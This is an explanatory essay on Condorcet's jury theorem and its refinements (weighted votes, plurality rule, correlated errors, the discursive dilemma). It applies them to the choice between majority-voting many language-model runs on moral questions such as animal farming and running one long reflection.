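# Condorcet jury theorems, epistemic democracy and the pooling of many AI moral judgments

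## The choice between many verdicts and one long reflection

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about when a majority vote is more likely to be correct than a single voter. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first one in 1785. Political philosophers have since used it to defend epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are justified at least partly because they tend to reach correct decisions. AI systems give the theorem another possible use. A company can run thousands of copies of one system at once, so it could ask all of them a hard moral question and adopt the majority's answer. Or it could use the same computation to have one copy think for a very long time.

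The stakes of that choice are highest in a proposal about the far future, which its supporters call the long reflection.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill are philosophers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They have argued that once humanity is reasonably safe from extinction, it should spend a long time working out what is of value before it settles space, instead of going straight on to remake space according to whatever values people then happen to hold. MacAskill described the idea in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), and Ord set it out in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* gives possible lengths from centuries to millions of years.

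MacAskill's argument starts from the record of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. People in the past confidently held many such mistaken views, and it would be odd if people today were the first to hold none. A society can ordinarily correct such mistakes later, but some decisions may make that impossible. MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in, and a writer in Prospect magazine relays his comparison of civilisation to molten glass, which people can shape only until it hardens. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he used this point to argue against utopian blueprints, since anyone who permanently fixes today's best guesses also fixes the errors nobody can see yet.

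Delay looks like a small sacrifice compared with that risk. MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that debate would take up one hundred-thousandth of its span, the equivalent of about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

The proposal has critics, including some close to its supporters. One objection in the EA Forum Wiki is that humanity cannot make itself safe without making many of the decisions it wanted to leave for the reflection. Lukas Gloor, in a passage that MichaelA reprints, points out that a future in the hands of careful and modest altruists is already one of the good ones, so the promise of later reflection helps least in the most dangerous futures. Both objections concern whether and when a long reflection will happen, and neither addresses how anyone should reason during it.

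### From millennia to weeks

Calendar time may be the wrong measure of a long reflection. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, notes that people in more recent, unpublished discussions take seriously a reflection lasting only weeks, because very fast AI systems would do most of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a writer at the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand.

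Large numbers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) are already running. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They were doing research and engineering, not moral philosophy. But MacAskill pictures ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years, or a hundred trillion person-years, and 30,000 agents working at a human pace would need more than three billion years to match that.

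The gap could close if the number of AIs grows, if they work faster, or both. By one estimate in *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, the AI population could grow 25-fold a year if the trends behind it continue. After about seven years at that rate, a platform that began with 30,000 agents would have enough to get through the whole hundred trillion in a single year. Such an extrapolation deserves little weight, but it explains why people now talk of weeks and years when they used to talk of millennia.

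In a paper covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic concedes that some things will not speed up, however clever machines become: observing a drug's effects over decades takes decades, elections follow the constitution's schedule, and friendships take years. Moral learning probably depends on slow experience too. People learned much of what was wrong with segregation by living under it, or by listening to those who did. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* has a related worry that any step in an argument may be mistaken, so the longer people reason without checking against the world, the more likely a disastrous mistake becomes.

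Being fast does not make an AI good at ethics. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The main obstacle is that there is no general way to verify an answer to a philosophical question, whereas a programmer can at least run the code.

MacAskill called it reckless to tell an AI to figure out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems supply arguments while people keep the judgment, at least at first. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go much further and give AIs most high-stakes decisions. Under either plan, someone has to choose how the AIs should reason, because even AIs that only advise must use some procedure to reach their advice.

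### Two ways to spend the computation

The systems at issue are language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Developers train a model by having it predict the next piece across an enormous body of text and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. They usually then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. To generate an answer, software picks one piece according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

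Models tend to do better on hard questions when they first write out a chain of reasoning, which is a sequence of intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the text the model works from, so later steps can build on it but can also carry over its mistakes.

The model normally picks at random, weighted by the probability it gives each option. For example, a model reasoning about farm animals might give a 55 per cent chance to discussing the suffering of caged hens next and a 45 per cent chance to discussing the livelihoods of farmers. One run may continue with the hens and another with the farmers, and because later text depends on earlier text, the two may reach opposite conclusions even though the model is unchanged. Researchers use this variation in repeated sampling, which means running one model many times on one question and collecting the answers. Each answer is a verdict, the voters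 whose verdicts are pooled are a panel, and the most common answer is the modal answer.

A compute budget that covers ten million words of reasoning could produce ten thousand chains of a thousand words each, with every chain ending in a verdict and the verdicts then counted. The same budget could instead go to a single long reflection, one continuous line of reasoning in which later steps build on earlier ones. That chain would be shorter than ten million words, because each word takes more compute as a chain gets longer. It also differs from the long reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose, in which billions of people argue with one another for generations. Human beings never had much choice about how to divide their thinking, because a person can think for only a few decades. A civilisation's thinking is spread over lifetimes, a great many of them side by side, connected by books and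 teachers. Whoever runs a language model can choose the number and length of the chains freely, within the limits of the machine.

James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay for Forethought, counts longer chains of reasoning, more agents and plurality voting among the ways to use extra computation to get better answers. On his reading of the evidence, early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 gained little or nothing from chains longer than those in their training. He thinks developers have begun to overcome this limit only in the last year or so, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects this to be easier in fields such as mathematics or computer security, where a system can recognise small steps of progress. Moral philosophy is presumably harder, so much of a ten-million-word reflection might be aimless.

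In a comment on Aldred's list, Gloor gives another reason to be wary of a long train of thought. The order in which people meet new considerations can affect where their reflection ends, perhaps because they hold a principle more firmly once it fits with everything else they already accept. If something similar is true of a model, a single long reflection reaches only one of a range of possible conclusions, and someone who runs it once never sees the others. A vote among many short chains does show that range, but no chain runs past a thousand words, so none can contain an argument that takes ten thousand words to work out.

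### A moral question to vote on

Is it wrong to raise and kill animals for food if they feel pain and people could eat well enough without them? A voter can answer "wrong" or "permissible". A mistaken answer is plausibly the sort of error that worries MacAskill. *For A Deep Reflection* lists factory farming with slavery and segregation as something a civilisation that left for the stars today might take with it, and expresses little doubt that it is wrong. Plenty of thoughtful people disagree, which is partly why the example is useful. The question also combines empirical and moral difficulties. Biologists can study which animals feel pain and how much of it a given kind of farm causes, but no experiment will settle how much a hen's pain should count against a person's dinner.

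Say a thousand runs of a model on a moral question about farming return 700 verdicts of "wrong" and 300 of "permissible". That count is evidence about the model, but it is good evidence about farming only if there is a correct answer, the runs tend towards it, and their errors do not coincide.

A correct answer might be a fact independent of all human minds, or it might be whatever people would accept after thinking everything through. Either way, it has to be something other than the result of the vote, or the vote could never be mistaken. Philosophers call this a procedure-independent standard. MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the right moral view, if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. Gloor takes seriously the possibility that small changes in the reflection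 procedure would lead the same person to quite different conclusions, none of them privileged. In that case, a split of 700 to 300 could still be grounds for a compromise, but counting the votes would not reveal a correct answer.

If the correct answer is "permissible", most of the thousand runs are wrong, and ten thousand more would return the same wrong majority by about the same margin, but with much greater apparent certainty. A poll of the free men of Aristotle's Athens would presumably have favoured slavery, and so would a larger one. The voters need competence, which is the probability that a voter's verdict is correct, averaged over a stated class of questions. It must be above one half when there are two possible answers. Because competence is an average, a model that is right on nine moral questions in ten may still be wrong about farming.

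The value of pooling verdicts also depends on whether the voters make the same errors. If each voter on a panel of a thousand has a competence of 60 per cent, and they all go wrong on the same 40 per cent of questions, the panel is right no more often than any one of its members. If their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's being right or wrong gives no information about whether another is, the majority will almost always be right, for reasons Condorcet's theorem makes exact. Voters who learned from the same sources tend to err together. Language models, for example, learned largely from text by people in societies where most people eat meat, and copies of one model also have identical parameters. MacAskill's test of convergence is therefore much weaker when the thinkers are copies, because they could easily agree without having found anything out.

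## Condorcet's theorem and what it proves

Condorcet published his theorem in the *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse*, a long essay on majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures* describes the essay as a pioneering use of probability theory on social questions. The theorem fell into obscurity after Condorcet's death, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. The original text does not follow modern mathematical conventions, so people now use later restatements, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

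The theorem concerns a panel that must choose between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. Each member votes for one, and the alternative with more votes wins. An odd number of members rules out ties. The theorem assumes that the voters are independent, so the chance that any given group of them are all right is the product of their separate chances. It also assumes that they are equally competent, meaning that each has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows without limit.

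### The formula and the proof

Take three voters who are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three may be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

For *n* voters, the probability that exactly *k* are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Adding this up over every possible majority gives the probability that the panel is right:

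P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

To see why P(n) rises, add two voters to a panel of *n*. They can change the result only if one alternative led by a single vote. If the correct answer was ahead by one, two mistaken newcomers overturn it, and if it was behind by one, two correct newcomers rescue it. Writing *n* as 2m + 1, the chance of a rescue minus the chance of an upset comes to

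C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048 to the panel's accuracy and going from three to five adds about 0.035. Each further pair helps a little less than the one before.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. The proportion of voters who are right has an average value of *p* and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The majority can be wrong only if that proportion falls short of *p* by at least p − 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of so large a shortfall to the variance divided by the square of the shortfall, which is

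p(1 − p) / [n(p − 1/2)²].

Since *p* stays fixed while *n* grows, this shrinks to zero, and the majority's accuracy goes to 1. The bound is crude. For 101 voters at *p* = 0.6, it puts the error rate at no more than 0.24, but the true rate is about 0.02.

### How good a single long reflection would have to be

Each entry in the table is the accuracy of a panel's majority, and therefore also the accuracy a single long reflection needs to match that panel.

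| Competence of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.021 | under 0.001 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.844 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 | over 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.922 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The entries for 11 or more voters at 0.51 and 0.60 match those List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy*. The other entries come from the same formula.

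If each short chain of reasoning is right 60 per cent of the time, a long reflection that is right 80 per cent of the time is more accurate than the majority of a panel of 11 chains, but much less accurate than the majority of a panel of 101. The previous section's budget of ten million words is enough for ten thousand short chains. Even if each were right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume independent errors, and majorities of voters who share evidence or training data are less accurate.

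Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* tabulates how many voters a panel needs to reach a given accuracy. Matching a long reflection that is right 90 per cent of the time takes about 39 independent voters if each has a 0.60 chance of being right, 163 at 0.55 and 4,104 at 0.51. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between *p* and one half, so a small gain in each voter's competence can greatly reduce the number of voters required. Suppose that chains ten times as long reached 0.55 instead of 0.51. A majority of a thousand of them would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, more often than a majority of ten thousand shorter chains with the same total length. The best use of a fixed budget may therefore be a moderate number of moderately long chains.

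### Voters who are worse than chance

The same proof covers the case where *p* is below one half. The factor 2p − 1 is then negative, so every added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and its accuracy falls towards zero. If each voter has a 0.40 probability of being right, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time with three voters and only 2 per cent of the time with 101. Hawthorne gives the example of a 435-member legislature whose members vote independently and pick the better of two proposals with an average probability of 0.45. If the vote totals roughly follow a bell curve, the legislature adopts the worse proposal at least 98 per cent of the time.

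So the reliability of a large panel's majority depends almost entirely on whether its members' average competence is above or below one half, and we cannot tell which from the result of the vote. Goodin points out, in a separate article on the theorem, that a 60 to 40 split in a large electorate is equally consistent with an average competence of 0.60 or 0.40. Similarly, when the thousand runs split 700 to 300 on farming, each run's chance of being right was either about 70 per cent or about 30 per cent, and whoever consults the panel needs other grounds for thinking that 70 is more likely.

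### Unequal voters, and two claims that come apart

Repeated runs of one model on one question all have the same chance of being right, but different models have different chances, as do different people. The theorem's second conclusion still largely holds when these chances differ. If the voters are independent and their average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the panel grows, even if many individuals are worse than chance.

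An average competence above one half guarantees much less for a small panel than for a large one. Three voters with competences of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30 average just under 0.52, but their majority is right only 49 per cent of the time. Adding voters can also make a group less accurate. A voter with a competence of 0.90 is right 90 per cent of the time alone, but if two voters at 0.60 join her with equal votes, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. Each newcomer is better than chance, but together they can outvote the much more competent first voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe an extreme case due to the economist Jacob Paroush. Every voter is above one half, but each newcomer is worse than the last, and competence falls towards one half so fast that the majority's accuracy does too.

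Condorcet's two conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge groups are practically infallible, are therefore separate claims. When voters differ in reliability, the second can hold while the first fails. The first can also hold without the second. For instance, a panel whose members all rely on the same sometimes misleading evidence can keep improving as it grows but level off well short of certainty.

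Dietrich and Spiekermann think the infallibility claim is false in almost every real decision. They say it has led some people to believe that crowds cannot err and others to conclude that jury theorems must be flawed. In their view, the claim about reliability is enough to give democracy strong support. Somebody deciding how to spend a computing budget may also need to know how accurate a panel can get. A panel whose accuracy rises with every added voter but never passes 70 per cent is a worse choice than a long reflection that is right 80 per cent of the time.

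The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one way to preserve the first claim when voters are unequally reliable, which is to draw the whole panel at random from a larger population. A bigger panel is then a new draw, not the old panel with weaker members added. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that larger panels chosen this way are again more reliable, provided everyone in the population is better than chance.

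### Weighing the votes

The voter at 0.90 would have no reason to fear her two colleagues if her vote counted for more. How much more follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, and a voter is as good at recognising one as the other. She is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for an answer if it is correct as she is if it is incorrect, so her vote multiplies the odds on that answer by p/(1 − p). Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the most accurate rule is to give every voter a weight of

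log [p/(1 − p)],

add up the weights on each side, and choose the heavier side. When all voters are equally competent the weights are equal too, and the rule is ordinary majority voting.

With natural logarithms, a voter at 0.90 has a weight of about 2.20 and a voter at 0.60 a weight of about 0.41. One long reflection that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore counts as much as between five and six short chains that are right 60 per cent of the time. The two methods can be combined by adding the long reflection's weighted vote to the votes of 101 short chains. If the chains split 53 to 48 against the long reflection, a lead of five, its answer still wins, but if they split 54 to 47, a lead of seven, the chains' answer wins. The errors of all the voters, including the long reflection, must again be independent.

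A voter with exactly a one-half chance of being right gets no weight, and a voter with a lower chance gets a negative weight, because her vote for an answer is evidence against it. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that nobody should stay below one half for long, since anyone who discovers that she is usually wrong can reverse all her judgments. But she has to discover this first, and accurate weights likewise depend on accurate estimates of competence. Making those estimates requires questions whose answers somebody already knows.

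### More than two answers

Many moral questions have more than two possible answers. A voter might think that raising animals for food is always wrong, that it is permissible if the animals live well, or that it is permissible in general. List and Goodin extended the theorem to such cases under plurality rule, where the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. They assume voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any single wrong answer. The correct answer is then the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the panel grows.

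When there are more than two answers, voters don't need to be right more than half the time, as long as they are more likely to choose the correct answer than any other. In one of List and Goodin's calculations, each voter has a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct answer and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing the two wrong ones. The correct answer wins outright with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001. This probability rises much more slowly when the correct answer is barely ahead. At 0.34 against 0.33 and 0.33, it wins outright less than half the time even among 1,001 voters. And if voters are more likely to choose one particular wrong answer than any other answer, the law of large numbers makes that answer nearly certain to win in a large group.

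The wording of the question matters more than this extension might suggest. Suppose voters are asked about raising animals for food, and each chooses the correct answer, "always wrong", with probability 0.40 and each of two other answers with probability 0.30. A large enough panel offered all three answers will almost certainly pick the right one. But if the same voters are asked whether the practice is always wrong, yes or no, and they keep their opinions, each says no with probability 0.60, and a panel of 101 gets the question right only about 2 per cent of the time.

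The political philosopher David Estlund has raised a related objection, known as the disjunction problem, that any option is a bundle of more specific ones, and a voter's competence may depend on how these are grouped. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the objection matters only when one option is much more specific than its rival. But moral questions often set one specific view against all the alternatives.

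Asking voters to rank the answers, rather than name only their first choice, helps somewhat. List and Goodin compared plurality rule with the Borda count, which gives each answer points according to its place in each voter's ranking. With 51 voters, each with a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct answer and 0.30 for each of two wrong ones, the correct answer wins 67 per cent of the time under plurality rule and 76 per cent under the Borda count. They had to assume how voters order their second and third choices, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.

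### Questions that depend on one another

The theorem covers one question at a time, but moral conclusions usually rest on several judgments. Suppose three voters consider an egg farm and agree that buying its eggs is wrong if and only if two premises are both true: the hens suffer severely, and such suffering matters more than people's enjoyment of eggs.

| | The hens suffer severely | Such suffering matters more than enjoyment | Buying the eggs is wrong |
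|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives a historical case from the social theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have one legislative chamber or two. Reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, and they did not want stability. Moderates also thought two chambers would stabilise it, and they did want stability. Radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. The groups were roughly equal in size, so one majority thought stability was desirable and another thought two chambers would bring it. Two chambers still lost, because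 the Assembly voted only on the conclusion.

A larger panel does not necessarily remove the contradiction. Suppose both premises about the egg farm are true, and each voter judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the other. A voter reaches the correct conclusion only by getting both premises right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because this is just below one half, a direct vote on the conclusion becomes slowly less reliable as the panel grows, and a majority of 101 voters is right only 42 per cent of the time. If the same 101 people vote on each premise instead, and the conclusion is drawn from those two results, it is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

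According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion depends roughly on which the voters judge more competently. People may recognise that an act is cruel and still give poor reasons for thinking so, and a vote on their reasons would then ignore their sound judgment about the act. If a large panel's majorities contradict one another, the panel is probably worse than chance on at least one of the three propositions. If independent voters were better than chance on all three, all three majorities would almost certainly be true, and true propositions cannot contradict one another. An observer can therefore detect the problem without knowing any of the answers.

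No method of counting votes removes this difficulty entirely. List describes a theorem he proved with Franz Dietrich about procedures for pooling judgments on connected propositions. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from the voters, always returns a complete and consistent set of verdicts, and decides each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, using the same rule for all. Such a procedure must either copy the opinions of one fixed individual or systematically reverse them. A panel that wants to avoid this has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can decide the conclusion from the votes on the premises, or it can require a majority of more than two thirds, which in the egg example would leave it with no verdict on anything.

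## Independence and the limit set by common causes

The high accuracy predicted by Condorcet's theorem depends on the assumption that voters are independent. Two independent voters with a competence of 0.6 are both wrong 16 per cent of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they are both wrong more often than that, their errors are positively correlated, and each is less likely to be right when the other is wrong.

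### Voters who never communicate

Keeping voters apart and having them vote in secret can stop them influencing one another, but it is not enough to make their votes independent, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) explain in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. They imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. It forbids them to communicate and adopts the majority view. But the economists all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. They also share theories, so one bad assumption about credit markets can mislead them all. Weather that gives them all headaches can also correlate their votes.

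The figures, the theories and the weather are common causes, which influence several voters at once. The resulting correlation is usually positive. If one economist turns out to be right, the figures were probably sound, so the others were probably right too.

*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) gives a more drastic example. Suppose we learn how 99 of the first 100 voters voted, and all 99 chose the wrong answer. Something, such as bad evidence, probably misled them, so we should expect the remaining voter to be wrong too. If the votes were independent, we could infer nothing about her vote from those 99 errors.

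### Holding the common causes fixed

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed. Dietrich illustrates this with flu, which causes both coughing and tiredness. In the general population, people who cough are more likely to be tired. Among people with flu, those who cough are no more likely to be tired than those who don't, provided flu is the only cause the two symptoms share.

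The same reasoning applies to the economists. Once we hold fixed the figures, the theories and the weather, only private causes remain, such as how well each economist slept. Their votes are then conditionally independent, meaning independent given the facts we have held fixed.

Dietrich uses this distinction to settle a disagreement. John Rawls thought that discussion before a vote undermines independence, whereas Jeremy Waldron thought that independence survives as long as people vote in isolation. Dietrich thinks each is right about a different kind of probability. The votes can be independent given one particular discussion. But some of the discussions a group might have go well and others go badly, so across all of them the votes tend to be right or wrong together.

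Condorcet's result still holds if votes are independent given the facts and every voter has the same competence, above one half, whatever those facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this out as a Conditional Jury Theorem. Under these conditions, accuracy rises with panel size and approaches 1.

### Why independence and competence rarely hold together

That further condition is very demanding. Dietrich argues that the considerations which make independence plausible usually make competence doubtful, and the other way round.

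Dietrich argues that competence and independence cannot both be justified, because independence requires us to hold many facts fixed and competence is plausible only if we hold few fixed. We call a judge competent because she is right more often than not over a large class of trials, in which misleading evidence is the exception. Independence requires us to fix the evidence and everything else that the judges in a particular trial have in common. Once we do, her record over other trials no longer settles how likely she is to be right in this one. For example, if an innocent defendant shouts "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, a judge who decides 90 per cent of her trials correctly may be almost certain to convict him.

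The two conditions are compatible. Both would hold for a class of questions on which nothing ever misled the voters, but someone consulting a panel can seldom tell whether her question belongs to such a class. If she sees that the evidence strongly suggests one answer, then according to Dietrich she can conclude only that the voters' competence on this question is close to 1 or close to 0. Finding out which may be harder than answering the question.

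The farming question fits this pattern. People who grew up eating meat share common causes such as habits, arguments and a picture of what farms are like. If we hold these fixed, the voters may well be independent, but each may be more likely to be wrong than right. If we average over all moral questions instead, the voters may be competent, but their errors on farming will tend to coincide.

Voters' competence also depends on which class of questions we average over. They may do well on moral questions in general but badly on questions about practices that most of them take part in. Dietrich asks for a natural class and rules out artificial ones such as "all the questions this person gets wrong". Moral questions in general and questions about common practices both seem to be natural classes, and the farming question belongs to both.

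### The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann responded by proving a theorem with a weaker condition on competence. The theorem still assumes that votes are independent given all their common causes, and that voters are equally competent on any given problem. But it allows voters to be worse than chance on some problems, as long as each level of competence above 0.5 is at least as common as the level equally far below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as common as 0.1.

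The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the result the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. Larger panels are still more reliable, but their accuracy now approaches

P(the facts are truth-conducive) + ½ P(the facts are neutral).

Facts are truth-conducive if they give each voter a better than even chance of being right, misleading if the chance is worse than even, and neutral if it is exactly even. Condorcet's theorem, applied to one problem at a time, explains the limit. The majority of a very large group is almost certainly right when the facts are truth-conducive, almost certainly wrong when they are misleading, and has an even chance of being right when they are neutral.

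Accuracy rises towards this limit because each problem on which voters are worse than chance can be matched with one on which they are better than chance by the same margin. For example, a problem on which competence is 0.4 is matched with one on which it is 0.6. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy falls on the first by exactly as much as it rises on the second. On any unmatched problems, voters do no worse than chance, so overall accuracy cannot fall.

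If the economists' problems are easy 80 per cent of the time and difficult 20 per cent of the time, a growing panel approaches an accuracy of 0.8. Raising accuracy further requires better evidence or better theories. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this makes education and deliberation important again. In the classical theorem both look unnecessary, because a large enough crowd of barely competent voters is practically infallible without them, and deliberation looks harmful because it threatens independence.

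The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions one possible way around the limit. If each new voter collects her own new evidence and judges by that alone, the total evidence grows with the panel. Copies of a model that only think over what they learned in training add no new evidence.

If the theorem's condition on competence fails, larger panels can be less reliable than smaller ones. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each economist has a 0.99 chance of being right on half of all problems and a 0.49 chance on the other, harder half. One economist is right 74 per cent of the time. A very large panel is right only about half the time, because its majority is almost certain to be wrong on the harder problems. The example breaks the condition because a competence of 0.49 occurs on half of all problems and its counterpart, 0.51, never occurs.

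### Repeated runs of one model

Repeated runs of a language model come close to satisfying conditional independence by design. The software makes fresh random choices in each run, so the runs are normally independent once we fix the model, its settings and the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, report that the dependence remaining between runs on the same question is close to zero. The question and the model are the common causes, and question-level competence is the probability that a run is correct once both are fixed. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives the same limit for yes-or-no questions, which is the share of questions on which this competence exceeds one half, plus half the share on which it equals one half.

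With any number of possible answers, the vote converges on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a bound on how fast this happens. Suppose there are *m* possible answers, and the modal answer is more probable than its nearest rival by a margin *g*. A vote among *n* runs then returns the modal answer with probability at least

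1 − (m − 1)e^(−ng²/2).

If a model answers "wrong" to the farming question 70 per cent of the time and "permissible" 30 per cent of the time, the gap between them, *g*, is 0.4, and 58 runs are enough for a majority vote to return "wrong" with 99 per cent probability. The number of runs needed does not depend on which answer is correct. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that, as runs are added, the level of agreement among them settles at the probability of the model's most likely answer, whichever answer is correct, so a large majority shows only that the model is consistent.

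*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example from programming, where researchers did have reference answers. They ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B nine times as a judge of whether pieces of work met each item on a checklist. For 80.2 per cent of the items, most of the nine verdicts were correct. For the other 19.8 per cent, a single verdict was correct 10.5 per cent of the time, a majority of three 6.5 per cent and a majority of seven 2.4 per cent. A majority of all nine was never correct on these items because the researchers grouped the items by that result.

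Suppose each run of a model has a 0.8 chance of being right on 70 per cent of moral questions and a 0.2 chance on the rest. Across all questions, one run is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A majority of 11 runs is right 98.8 per cent of the time on the first group and 1.2 per cent of the time on the second, or about 69.5 per cent overall. With more runs, the figures for the two groups approach 100 and 0 per cent, so no majority of runs can be right more than 70 per cent of the time overall. Someone who knew only the average of 0.62 and assumed independence would expect a majority of 101 runs to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

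A single long reflection that gets 75 per cent of these questions right is therefore better than a panel of any size. The panel's limit would rise if each run reasoned better. For example, if better reasoning raised competence from 0.2 to 0.6 on a third of the hard questions, the limit would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. Experiments are needed to find out whether longer reasoning has this effect.

A different model might have a competence of 0.95 on easy moral questions, such as whether torturing someone for fun is wrong, and 0.45 on contested ones, which is slightly worse than a coin flip. Suppose 45 per cent of the questions are easy and the other 55 per cent are contested.

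| Question-level competence | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on 70% of questions, 0.20 on 30% | 0.620 | 0.658 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 on 45% of questions, 0.45 on 55% | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.45 |

On a single run, the model with the contested questions is the more accurate one. Three runs help it slightly, because they remove most of its occasional errors on the easy questions. With more runs, its growing losses on the contested questions outweigh any gain, and a huge panel is right only 45 per cent of the time. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) identified that accuracy can rise and then fall in this way when a set of questions mixes easy and hard ones. It also described the reverse pattern, in which accuracy falls and then recovers.

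Bay and Yearick distinguish producing a correct answer from identifying it. On a question where the model's competence is 0.2, the majority of 11 runs is nearly always wrong, but at least one of the 11 is right 91 per cent of the time. A programmer who can test each answer could find the right one. Nobody has such a test for moral questions, but a reader might recognise a better argument in the minority's reasoning, which is lost when only the verdicts are counted.

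### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have long used a single number to measure how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. They need it because people in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them reveals less about a town than interviewing five strangers. Bay and Yearick apply Leslie Kish's formula for this number to repeated runs.

Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each voter's competence is *p*, each vote has a variance of p(1 − p). Let *r* be the average correlation between two votes. The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* separate variances, plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters:

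np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the proportion of votes that are right:

p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For *m* independent votes, that variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

and this *m* is the effective number of votes. If *r* is zero, it equals *n*. If *r* is positive and stays the same as the panel grows, *m* can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, ten votes are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9.

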